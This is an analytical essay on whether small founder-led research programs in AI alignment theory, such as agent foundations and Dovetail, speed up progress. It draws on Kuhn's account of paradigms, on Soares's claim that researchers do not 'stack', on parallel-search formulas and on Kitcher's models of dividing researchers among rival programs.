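# Founder-Led Research Programs in AI Alignment Theory: Useful Exploration or Wasted Effort

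## Founder-led programs and the idea of a field without a paradigm

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems that may become more capable than those people. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A minority work on theory, much of it in small programs that grow out of one person's ideas and have only a few collaborators. Some researchers think a young field should explore this way while nobody knows which approach is right. Others think the work never accumulates, because each founder starts from the beginning and the results go unused when hardly anyone else can build on them.

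Many of the programs belong to agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents and goals are and how agents reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started most of this research. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair says he wants an account of agents from which people could derive how a powerful AI system will act and how to build a safe one. He compares this to how Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about moving bodies, and how the Church–Turing thesis (that a simple abstract machine can compute anything a mechanical procedure can) let them work out what computers can and cannot do.

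"Optimization" roughly means steering the world into a small set of the many states it could be in. Evolution seems to do this, and so do people. It is less clear whether a ball does it by rolling to the bottom of a hill, or a bottle cap by keeping water in the bottle. Altair keeps a list of such cases, and a good definition has to classify each of them sensibly before theorems about it are of much use. This work doesn't require running an AI model. Altair's reason for relying on theory is that people may get only one chance to build a very powerful system safely, so they couldn't build prototypes and fix them as usual.

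### What makes a program founder-led

In a founder-led program, one person supplies the problems, concepts and methods, and the work advances mainly through that person and a few close collaborators. Three questions help identify such a program: who decides what the problems are, who besides the founder can extend the results rather than only cite or explain them, and what other people could still do with the work if the founder stopped tomorrow. A professor's laboratory also centers on one person, but a student who leaves it usually takes away methods that other laboratories would recognize.

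The answers can be mixed, as they are for Dovetail, the research group that Altair leads. Altair began alone, with "no advisors or teammates". The *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes the later decision to mentor other people and recruit them for parts of Altair's own agenda. According to Altair's *About this wiki*, one person was writing all of the group's reference pages when they went up. In these respects the group is plainly founder-led, but when Dovetail (2025) advertised for new fellows, several of the suggested projects started from other people's work. These included extending a theorem by Touchette and Lloyd to several time steps and solving a problem that John Wentworth and David Lorell had posed. According to the same advertisement, newcomers need about six weeks to see how the concepts relate to the research problems, which is not long by the standards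 of graduate mathematics, and results usually take longer than the ten weeks of the fellowship.

### Six programs and their sizes

The best public source on the size of these programs is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue that covered about 70 research agendas that year. It estimates the size of many of them in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one. The FTE figures below come from this review, and the size given for Dovetail comes from the group's own advertisement.

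| Founder and program | What the researchers work on | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth: natural abstractions | A theory of how minds form concepts and when one mind's concepts translate into another's | 1 to 10 FTEs |
| Vanessa Kosoy: the learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents, human and artificial, that defines what it means for two of them to be aligned | 3 FTEs |
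| Scott Garrabrant: factored space models, formerly finite factored sets | A mathematics of cause and time | No estimate; six authors on one recent paper |
| Sam Eisenstat: condensation | A mathematical theory of concepts | No estimate; one author |
| Paul Christiano: the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Formal explanations of a neural network's behavior that would predict when an unfamiliar input leads to extreme behavior | 1 to 10 FTEs |
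| Alex Altair: Dovetail | Definitions and theorems about agents and optimization | Two leaders and roughly 4 to 6 others |

These programs differ in how far they depend on their founders. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and describes the doctoral research and the program as the same work. Garrabrant's program draws on outside work, Judea Pearl's theory of causality. *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time* tries to spell out the link because Garrabrant's own remarks leave it implicit. ARC is the hardest to place. Arb Research names five people under ARC's line of work, and Christiano is not among them. One of the papers listed there, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, tests a conjecture that Eric Neyman, one of the five, had written about. ARC therefore looks less founder-led than the others on the second and third questions.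 Dovetail is still growing. In April, the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice that the group was again recruiting paid fellows, with money from ARIA, a British government research funder.

Arb Research acknowledges that its estimates are rough. Its team spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and says it lacks specialist knowledge of nearly every topic. A range of 1 to 10 could describe either a lone researcher or a respectable university group. The entries also don't correspond to individual founders. For the 2025 edition, the team grouped work less by "charisma" and more by type of solution, so the natural abstractions entry names Eisenstat and the physicist Fernando Rosas alongside Wentworth. The online version of that entry, *Natural abstractions*, also lists Garrabrant's six-author paper and Eisenstat's theory among the outputs. Eisenstat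 appears again under agent foundations, which has no size estimate, so anyone who adds the entries together will count some people twice. A reader from AE Studio, a company with its own entry, reported that three of the paper titles in that entry were made up, although their links were real.

Even at the top of every range, the six programs total a few dozen people. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs work on the standard industrial approach, which is to repeatedly adjust a trained model until its outputs improve.

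### Kuhn's account of science before a paradigm

People who work in these programs often describe their field as preparadigmatic, an idea that comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn's chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, from the 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, defines a paradigm as a past achievement that was impressive enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave that group plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* is one example. Researchers who share a paradigm can take the foundations for granted and get on with detailed work, which Kuhn calls normal science.

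Before Newton, people who wrote about light had no common body of belief to rely on, so each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Some held that light was particles coming off objects, others that it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that something went out from the eye. Each school favored the observations its own theory explained best, and either patched the theory to fit the rest or left them for later. In their books, writers argued with rival schools as much as they examined nature.

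Kuhn's fuller example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. Most read each other's books, and all drew on the same general picture of nature as particles and mechanism, yet their theories had "no more than a family resemblance". One group treated attraction and the production of charge by rubbing as basic, and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. A second treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction, the passage of electricity through a material. A third group began from conduction and treated electricity as a fluid, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

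Several of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge that at least two investigators arrived at independently in the early 1740s. Benjamin Franklin set out to explain the jar, and his success won more people over to his theory than any other argument did. The theory never properly accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, but electricians stopped reopening the fundamentals. They built specialized equipment, chose narrower problems, and increasingly wrote short articles for one another instead of books for the educated public. Kuhn dates the change to between 1740 and 1780, and notes that the list of known electrical phenomena hardly grew in the half-century after 1740.

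The losing schools faded. Franklin wrote that the Abbé Nollet, the leading electrical researcher in continental Europe in the mid-1700s, lived to see himself "the last of his Sect, except Mr. B.", who was Nollet's pupil.

The likeness to agent foundations is easy to see. Altair writes that confusion is the norm there and that researchers do not yet understand even the basic objects they study. Abram Demski, a longtime agent foundations researcher whom Arb Research quotes at the end of its review, recalls a decade in which partnerships began as a common project and then drifted apart, usually over some deep disagreement about taste. (The same passage goes on to describe an unexpected coming together in the spring of one year, so Demski does not think the drift is permanent.)

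### What Kuhn describes and what he recommends

Kuhn clearly prefers research under a shared paradigm to the competing schools that precede it. Research on electricity became more effective once the schools stopped arguing, and he calls the product of unguided fact-gathering a "morass". He doesn't offer a method for moving from competing schools to a paradigm, or claim that having more schools speeds the change. So even if alignment theory is now where research on electricity was before its paradigm, Kuhn's history is not an argument for founder-led programs.

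Kuhn also does not promise that a field without a paradigm will acquire one. He calls the road to consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and finds it surprising that the early disagreements ever die down. He leaves open which parts of social science have acquired a paradigm. His main examples are fields that did, and a reader who looks only at those will overestimate the odds. In a footnote he mentions astrology and "romantic" chemistry, whose followers carried on for a long time in growing isolation from the rest of science. To its members, such a school may look much like one that is about to succeed. The clearest sign of a science that Kuhn can name is a paradigm that already guides the whole group's research, so this sign cannot be used to predict which school, if any, will supply one.

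The Leyden jar is probably the chapter's best evidence for letting individual researchers pursue their own ideas. The fluid theorists pursued a belief that fitted badly with half the evidence, and it led them to a device that Kuhn thinks casual exploration might never have produced. But the jar was a physical object that anyone could build, and every rival theory then had to account for it. Agent foundations has no comparable object. Altair says the field begins with something that people expect to be powerful and dangerous once it exists, rather than with something observable that nobody can explain. Computability may be the better precedent. Altair points to the near-unanimous agreement that the theory captured what a mechanical procedure is, which was reached without experiments. It is unknown whether any definition of an agent will earn that kind of agreement.

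Kuhn revised this picture in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, conceding that the early schools have paradigms of their own. A mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies hard puzzles, gives clues to their solution, and more or less guarantees that a clever person will solve them. He adds that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of people rather than a subject, and that a scientific community may have fewer than twenty-five members. The postscript also comes close to arguing for letting researchers pursue different approaches. Scientists share values such as simplicity and plausibility but apply them differently, and Kuhn suggests that this may be how a community spreads its risks. Without scientists willing to take a chance on new theories, there would be few or no revolutions, but science would stop if everyone embraced each one.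 However, he is talking about established communities whose members already agree on a great deal.

Paul Feyerabend rejected the sequence altogether. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he argues that rival theories and the stubborn pursuit of a single theory always exist side by side, and that they should. On this view, having many competing programs does not show that a field is young, and nobody should expect a paradigm to end the competition. The philosopher Imre Lakatos wanted to judge a line of research only after it had had time to develop. Feyerabend replied that nobody can apply such a standard without a deadline, and that any deadline is open to the question "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" The same question applies to every founder-led program that has yet to produce something others can use.

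### Whether the label fits

One alignment researcher from outside effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, objects that "preparadigmatic" is a word used mainly in and around that movement. This critic has read widely and found many authors who say the field needs more research and fresh ideas. But the critic found the claim that the whole field lacks a paradigm almost exclusively on the movement's own forum, on the websites of the neighboring rationalist community, and in agendas and courses from effective altruism. Academic researchers who work on alignment problems mostly don't make this claim, and instead work within a framework taken from machine learning.

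The critic also suspects that the label lasts because it is convenient. Some funders have said they want to support preparadigmatic research, which gives researchers a reason to stay preparadigmatic. Forum readers reward posts about the missing paradigm more than posts that use a chosen framework to design something. These are one reader's impressions, not based on any count, and the label may be accurate even if it is convenient.

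Defenders can answer by narrowing the claim that the field lacks a paradigm. They can apply it only to agent foundations and Christiano's more speculative proposals, and accept that research on the internals of neural networks and on biased training data has a paradigm because the machine learning community supports it. The critic agrees that the last two areas have one. Altair also makes the claim specifically about agent foundations when introducing Dovetail's work. The narrower claim is much easier to defend because it excludes the hundreds of people who share methods and standards of success with the rest of machine learning. The critic associates MIRI and Wentworth with a stronger claim, that established institutions are using entirely the wrong tools. Kuhn's history gives researchers at those institutions no reason to accept that criticism of their work.

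The critic replies to the narrower claim by saying that agent foundations does have a paradigm within its own small community. Under Kuhn's 1969 account, the field can still be called preparadigmatic, because each program can have its founder's paradigm, as the fluid theorists had theirs, while the programs share none.

The critic's most serious charge is that someone who thinks every existing framework is fundamentally mistaken has an excuse to ignore what everyone else writes. Unlike the guesses about motive, people can check this for each program. Dovetail does well on this check, since its project list refers new fellows to Wentworth and Lorell's open problem and to a theorem by Richens and colleagues on why general agents need a model of the world.

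## Whether more programs shorten the search

Dovetail's fellows start from problems in other people's research programs, but those programs won't necessarily finish any sooner as a result. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers mostly fail to speed each other up. He thought they didn't "stack", meaning that making a team of highly skilled people four times as large wouldn't let it finish in about a quarter of the time.

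As evidence, Soares says that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Paul Christiano get no synergy from each other's programs. Adding John Wentworth doesn't really speed up either of them, adding Adam Shimi doesn't speed up the other three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work doesn't overlap with any of theirs. Whenever someone has the vision and drive to lead research, he says, they lead it in a new direction. A leader does sometimes find one or two collaborators who see the problem the same way, and Soares guesses that they, along with operations staff and others, could make the leader about twice as fast. He had also tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

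Soares calls it healthy for founders to start separate research programs. He reasons that the space of possible ideas is enormous and few people have an intuition strong enough to guide them through it, so the next person who does will probably start far from everyone else. He thinks fields often grow this way, with later generations following whoever found something good, as they followed Newton or Grothendieck.

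Soares also calls it a reason to worry, and gives a toy model to show why. Suppose every program would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work. The first founder would finish 30 years after starting, and later founders couldn't bring that date forward. Soares says the model is crude. Real paths differ in length, so new people must help at least a little.

All this rests on one well-placed person's impressions, and readers objected to several parts of it. One pointed out that hardly any large project stacks in this sense, since nobody expects a million people to build a power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. Another thought that collaborators had greatly amplified both Einstein and Grothendieck. A third partly blamed the forums where alignment researchers publish, because their readers reward people who reinvent existing work in their own terms, whereas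 academic journals make authors build on it. If so, the failure to stack is partly a habit that can be changed.

It is also unsurprising that a handful of leaders failed to pair up. In a forum thread called *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a commenter with academic experience estimated that two competent researchers interested in the same topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each other more productive on a new problem. They need to frame the problem similarly and get along. Ten researchers make 45 pairs. If those odds apply to each pair separately, the chance of at least one match among the ten is about 20% at the higher odds and 4% at the lower. An even chance would take about 17 to 38 researchers, all of whom would have to know each other. The six programs described earlier have only a few dozen people in total.

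### If every program succeeds in the end

The most direct reply to the toy model came from a commenter who found its fixed 30 years strange. Research times vary, so the commenter suggested an exponential distribution, in which an unfinished program's chance of finishing in the next year stays the same however long it has been running. If the mean is 30 years, that chance is about 3.3%.

The chance that one such program is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). The chance that n independent programs are all unfinished is that number raised to the nth power, or e^(−nt/30), which is the formula for a single program with a mean of 30/n years. So five programs produce their first success after 6 years on average, and ten after 3. As the commenter noted, this is as soon as if all the founders had worked together on one project.

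A weakness of the exponential model, though, is that it gives a founder who began last week the same chance of finishing this year as one who has worked for twenty years. It assumes that earlier results, including a founder's own, don't help anyone finish sooner.

Another commenter pointed out that the two views are compatible, because running many programs at once can help a great deal even if each one needs some minimum amount of serial time, which extra people cannot shorten. *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms* (Truchet, Richoux and Codognet, 2012) works out the mathematics for algorithms whose run times vary widely because they make random choices. The user starts n copies on n processors and stops them all when the fastest finishes. If the run times are exponential and start from zero, n processors make the search n times as fast on average. If every run needs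 at least a time x₀, the average falls only to x₀ + 1/(nλ), where 1/λ is the average time a single run takes beyond the minimum. In one of the paper's examples, the minimum is 100 and the average remainder is 1,000, so no number of processors can make the search more than 11 times as fast.

For research programs, let m be the minimum serial time in years and keep the average total at 30. The average wait for the first success is then

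m + (30 − m)/n

The value of m is 30 in Soares's toy model and 0 in the commenter's reply. The table gives the average wait in years.

| Minimum serial time | 1 program | 2 programs | 5 programs | 10 programs | Limit with ever more programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 30 | 15 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 years | 30 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 years | 30 | 25 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

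Soares also suggested supporting one founder well enough to double their speed, which gives 15 years whatever m is. Five unsupported founders take 14 years if m is 10 and 22 years if m is 20, so they are faster when m is below 11.25. With ten founders, that threshold is still only about 13.3, and it stays below 15 however many are added. If more than half of the average 30 years is unavoidably serial, one founder at double speed therefore beats any number at normal speed.

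That result depends on support shortening the serial part too. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggests how it might. Other people could cook for the researcher and mow the lawn, and experts could be on call to answer questions that would otherwise take days of reading. The researcher would still have to take every step, but could take more of them in a year. It is doubtful that they could take twice as many, since someone who needs months to get used to an idea may need them even with this support. If support speeds up only the non-serial part, a supported founder does no better than two unsupported ones (20 years if m is 10), and five founders always do better.

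The comparison also ignores cost. Five founders need five salaries, and one supported founder may need fewer. Suppose doubling a founder's speed takes two full-time helpers, and everyone is paid the same. Six salaries would then pay for either six founders working alone or two with support. If m is 10, the six take 13.3 years and the two take 10. The break-even value of m drops to about 4.3 years, so on equal budgets the case for supporting existing founders is much stronger than the first comparison suggests. It is stronger still if founders are harder to find than helpers, as Soares believes.

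Several other assumptions favor having many programs. The formula assumes that the tenth founder is as able as the first and that all ten start on the same day. It also requires someone to notice when a program has succeeded. The algorithms that Truchet and colleagues studied return only correct solutions, so the first run to finish has solved the problem. A founder who announces a theory of agency after 14 years may not have succeeded. Truchet and colleagues could also time many runs of the same algorithm and fit a curve to the results, but nobody has timed a complete solution to alignment. The 30 years is Soares's illustration, and m is unknown.

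The formula also leaves out the effect programs have on each other. One commenter argued that each new founder starts closer to a solution because earlier founders have already explored the problem. People new to the field can read why an obvious idea fails and save themselves a year, which would make m shorter for later programs. Soares raises a more pessimistic possibility, that perhaps only people who start out learning from the first generation's failures can see which approaches work. In that case the serial time spans several careers, and recruiting more people into the first generation would do little to shorten it.

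Averages can mislead if there is a deadline, and Soares is interested in serial time because he fears there is one. Suppose the answer has to arrive within ten years. If m is 5, five programs have a 63% chance of at least one success by then, compared with 45% for one founder at double speed and 18% for one without help. If m is 10, the five programs have no chance, while the founder at double speed still has a 39% chance. The value of extra programs therefore depends heavily on m, which nobody knows.

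### If most programs fail

Soares's model and the exponential reply both assume that every program eventually succeeds. One commenter thought it more accurate to assume that most current directions will achieve almost nothing, and that nobody can tell which ones until someone has explored them. On that view, the main reason to start another program is to make it more likely that anyone succeeds at all.

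If each program succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1, five programs have a 41% chance and ten have a 65% chance. Someone in the thread on serial theory work wanted to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, guessing that 1% would succeed. At that rate, a hundred teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, slightly less than ten programs with p at 0.1.

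This result depends heavily on the programs being independent. Suppose they would all fail if a shared premise were false, and the premise is false with probability c. The chance of at least one success becomes (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n), where p is now each program's chance of success if the premise is true.

| Chance that the shared premise is false | 5 programs | 10 programs | Limit with ever more programs |
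|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 65% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 8% | 13% | 20% |

However many programs share a premise, their combined chance of success cannot exceed 1 − c. Adding programs still helps, since going from five to ten multiplies that chance by the same factor in every row, but it also matters what the next program assumes. Suppose ten programs share a premise that has an even chance of being false. An eleventh that shares it adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of success, while one that doesn't share it but is just as likely to succeed on its own adds about 3.4. A founder whose assumptions look eccentric to all ten may therefore be the better addition.

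### The premise that theories of agency share

Most of the programs described earlier seem to share the premise that agency has a short, exact mathematical theory that covers very different kinds of agent. Altair's comparison with Newton's *Principia* makes this premise explicit. Kosoy once defended a similar premise, arguing that Occam's razor should lead people to expect a simple theory of rationality because the razor is itself a basic principle of reason. Wentworth and Sam Eisenstat hope for a general theory of concepts. Christiano's program at ARC depends on the premise less, since an explanation of why one neural network behaves as it does could be useful even if it were long and ugly.

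In August 2026, readers debated this premise in the comments on a retrospective on the alignment field by Richard Ngo, a former research engineer in AI safety who had taken up agent foundations two years earlier. One reader agreed with Ngo that most current safety work was bad, but didn't understand why he thought so highly of agent foundations. The reader wrote that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, so any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. To this reader, even studying human intelligence more closely seemed more relevant.

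Ngo replied by asking whether, before Newton, the reader would have called physics too complicated for anything as simple as F = ma, and whether they would have said the same about life before Darwin or mathematical thought before Turing. He argued that the best theories are so elegant that hardly anyone can imagine beforehand that the world fits them. This makes it hard to tell a messy subject from one that only looks messy because nobody understands it yet. In many fields, he said, though not all, assuming the subject was messy turned out to be a mistake.

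The reply works against the claim that a compact theory is impossible because none is in sight, but it helps much less in estimating how probable one is. Newton, Darwin and Turing are on the list because they succeeded. A fair estimate of c would also have to count the subjects where people looked for a compact theory and never found one, which nobody in the exchange tried to do. Another reader made a better point on Ngo's side, that only MIRI and a few academics have come close to seriously attempting a physics-like theory of intelligence, while the effort put into deep learning has been huge. If so, their lack of success so far is only weak evidence that the premise is false.

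Ngo's appeal to Darwin is odd because he had once used evolution to argue for the other side. In an earlier essay, he contrasted momentum, which physicists can define with an equation, with evolutionary fitness, which no biologist can calculate from a simple formula because it depends on everything about an organism and its surroundings. He suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, and said this was closely tied to his doubts about agent foundations. He replied to Kosoy's argument from Occam's razor that mathematics can analyze tic-tac-toe without being simpler than tic-tac-toe. The analogy implies that a mind can find simple laws even if no simple laws describe the mind.

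Abram Demski's reply to that essay is probably the best defense of the programs, because it requires less of a theory of agents. Demski agreed that rationality is more like fitness than momentum, but didn't think this mattered much. The theory of evolution explains a great deal even though nobody can write down a fitness function, and a biologist who didn't have the theory should want to invent it. If a theory of agents only has to be as exact as Darwin's, the premise is weaker and c is smaller. But a founder who promises theorems that hold for systems nobody has built yet needs a theory closer to the exactness of Newton's.

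Some people who have worked on these problems for years are also doubtful. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt, who has made attempts for about a decade, writes that minds are big, complex and interdependent, and that anyone who discusses only neat mathematical or empirical things is searching under the streetlight. In the comments, tsvibt compares solving alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most agent foundations work is like the mathematics of the time, which is healthy to have and eventually leads to calculus, but takes a very long time. This criticism is more about m than c, and extra programs cannot shorten the serial minimum. tsvibt guesses that some other kind of work has a better chance, but doesn't know what it is.

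Another early contributor, whom a well-known paper on cooperation between computer programs credits with its main result, told Ngo that agent foundations was "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems now being developed. The research programs could also all fail together if a compact theory exists but doesn't describe the machines that companies build.

None of these exchanges includes a numerical estimate of c. A funder who thinks it is about a half should look for founders who don't expect a compact theory. Such founders will be hard to find among people who came to the subject by reading the existing founders' work.

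### An attempt to create new founders

All these calculations treat the number of programs as something funders can choose. Adam Shimi, one of the people on Soares's list, had already tried to increase that number. In 2022 he ran Refine, a three-month incubator at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes grants for this kind of work.

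Shimi believed that existing training schemes could not produce truly new approaches, because they placed newcomers under established researchers. A newcomer who learns the problem from Wentworth or Kosoy also learns their way of seeing it. People who avoided mentors, however, got almost no feedback. Refine was meant to give participants feedback without passing on an established researcher's view of the problem. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and what makes alignment hard. They spent the next ten developing and writing up ideas, while Shimi, as a generalist mentor, looked for flaws in them. Conjecture paid participants a stipend and did not require them to work on its own research.

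Five people took part between August and October 2022: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the alignment field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi (2022) writes that the program aimed to produce more researchers with "their own radically different agendas". It sought relentlessly resourceful people with a type of mind unusual in the alignment community. Shimi scored the outcome as 0 out of 5. By the end, two of the five participants were pursuing their own research ideas, though these were not radically different from established approaches. Another was still putting an agenda together, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt a need for more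 training before working on alignment directly.

The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research. All five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though other researchers were more negative.

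Shimi attributes the zero to not optimizing the program for its goal, starting with advertising. Refine recruited through effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were similar in many ways, and there was no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist among them. Selection was also too loose. A founder has to want to start conceptual work immediately, tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate ideas, and be able to make mistakes and change course. Most of the five participants did well on these points, but each was weak on at least one. The teaching also relied heavily on Shimi's own concepts. In hindsight, Shimi would have started with a broad survey of existing research and had participants challenge their own understanding of the problem much earlier.

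The recruitment mistake matters most for the question of shared premises. Even if Refine had produced five new founders, they would have come from the community whose assumptions the existing founders already share, so n would have risen but c might hardly have changed. But reaching other kinds of people is difficult. Even PIBBSS, a fellowship that assembled a more varied group, had trouble reaching people in the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

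Five people is a very small sample. If one participant in ten went on to found a radically new program, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. Zero successes in five is strong evidence only against success rates above about 45%. Shimi also counted very early. The index of posts about *Refine* dates the retrospective to 24 November 2022, a few weeks after the program ended, and an agenda that would take 30 years to complete may not yet look radical after three months.

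Someone who had discussed the program with Shimi later argued that this measure was too harsh. This person expected very few new directions even if the organizers did everything right, and thought the most common kind of success would be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, the two participants with their own ideas count in Refine's favor. But in the calculation above, variations do less for the field than new directions, because a variation usually keeps the premises of the original approach. The gentler measure is fairer to the participants, but meeting it doesn't show that an incubator can supply the kind of founder the field lacks most.

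Shimi came to doubt the goal as well as the method, because creating new researchers leaves the hard questions, such as what solving alignment would require, to the next generation. That might be sensible with plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but Shimi had a research plan and went back to it. No second group was planned. Someone in the later discussion agreed that three months was clearly too short and wanted another attempt. They would judge it by whether established researchers thought the participants were well on the way to promising new directions. The person who had called the first measure harsh replied that whoever ran a longer program would face a high bar, since it would have to be better for participants than what they would have done otherwise.

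## How to divide researchers among rival programs

Refine tried to create more founders. Research funders also have to decide where existing researchers should work, and philosophers of science have built mathematical models of that choice since 1990. These models account for how much a program gains as people join it, whereas the completion-time calculations above treated a program as one founder with one speed.

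### Why researchers crowd into one program

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. But only model building could have revealed the structure, so they still haven't found it.

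Kitcher describes each method by a return function, which gives the chance that the method finds the answer if n people work on it. The function starts at zero, rises as people join, and levels off at the method's chance of success with unlimited labor. A community that wants the answer should assign each person to the method where they most raise the overall chance of success. That may be the method less likely to succeed, if the likelier one already has plenty of people.

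An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Ten researchers can each work on approach A or approach B. With n researchers, A succeeds with probability 0.6n/(n + 4) and B with probability 0.3n/(n + 1). For simplicity, at most one approach can succeed, as Kitcher also assumes. As n grows, A's probability of success approaches 0.6 and B's approaches 0.3, but B gets close to its limit with fewer people.

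| People on A | People on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Chance that either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The best split is seven researchers on A and three on B. Moving three people from A to B lowers A's chance of success by less than 0.05 and gives B a chance of about 0.23. Moving a fourth would add only 0.015 to B's chance and lower A's by about 0.022. The same split would still be best if both approaches could succeed independently, with a 0.52 chance of at least one success.

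Now suppose all ten researchers are on A and each wants only to be in the program that is more likely to succeed. Nobody leaves, because A has a 0.43 chance of success and a researcher working alone on B would have a 0.15 chance. If a manager imposed the best split, it wouldn't last, because each of the three people on B could go from a 0.23 chance to a 0.40 chance by joining A.

Researchers don't always converge on the better approach, either. Suppose the ten choose one at a time. The first has a 0.12 chance on A and a 0.15 chance on B, so chooses B. The second would still have 0.12 on A but 0.20 on B, so also chooses B. The rest follow, and the community ends up with a 0.27 chance, the worst in the table.

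Kitcher also works out when a community should divide if each method's chance of success rises fastest with the first people to join. With n people, that chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the ceiling and k is how quickly the method responds to effort. If N people are choosing between two methods with the same k, both methods should get some people whenever ln(p₁/p₂) is less than kN, where p₁ is the higher ceiling. If one ceiling is twice the other, the community should divide whenever putting everyone on the better method would bring that method more than halfway to its ceiling.

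People can believe one theory and work on another, but Kitcher argues that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. Working on the less likely theory starts to make sense only when other people are already working on the likelier one. The geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical calculations seemed to rule it out. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few people did this, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable.

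### How credit spreads researchers out

Kitcher's chemists do better as a group if each wants personal credit. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone in the successful program is equally likely to be that person. With all ten researchers on A, each has a 0.043 chance of the prize, while someone who moves to B alone has a 0.15 chance. Researchers therefore keep moving until six are on A and four on B. Each then has a 0.06 chance, and anyone who moved would have less. Although nobody was trying to help the community, its overall chance of finding the structure is 0.60, almost the best possible.

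Michael Strevens applied similar reasoning to the priority rule, the custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and little or nothing to anyone close behind. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) explains the rule as a way of distributing resources among research programs. Researchers who want credit have to consider how much they would add to a program as well as how promising it is, so a promising program becomes less attractive when many others already work on it. The rule works especially well when a second success adds little to the first, as with discovering the structure of a molecule.

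The priority rule can also work badly. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how it might fail to direct scientists to the right work. Romero (2017) objects that the argument for the rule assumes published findings will replicate, and that the rule discourages people from checking whether they do. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2020) point out that credit also depends on how news of a discovery travels through a community.

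A more basic difficulty is that Kitcher assumes anyone can recognize a correct answer once a method delivers it, but in alignment theory nobody can yet tell whether a theory of agency is correct. For now, credit comes from readers and funders. If alignment forums reward reinvention, as one of Soares's readers complained, founding a program earns credit whether or not the program succeeds. Researchers will then spread out more than the return functions justify, which is the opposite of the problem Kitcher's chemists had.

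Alignment research could be too concentrated on the standard industrial approach and, within theory, divided among too many programs. The industrial approach has far more people than the six theory programs, and Kitcher's argument is a good reason to keep some people on theory even if most researchers think it less likely to work. But that argument doesn't show that the few dozen people in those programs should be divided six ways. Whether they should depends on how each program's progress changes as people join it.

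### When small programs are too small

Kitcher considers a second kind of return function, for methods that achieve little until enough people work on them. The chance of success is p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of people divided by the number at which adding more stops helping, and p is the chance of success at that number.

Suppose ten researchers can choose among five approaches, at most one of which can succeed, and each approach has a ceiling of 0.15 on its chance of success, however many people work on it. If two people are enough to reach the ceiling, splitting into five pairs gives a total chance of 0.75, while putting all ten on one approach gives only 0.15. If reaching the ceiling takes ten people and a pair gets only about a tenth of the way there, the five pairs have a total chance of about 0.08. That is about half the chance they would have if they all worked on one approach,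 even one picked at random.

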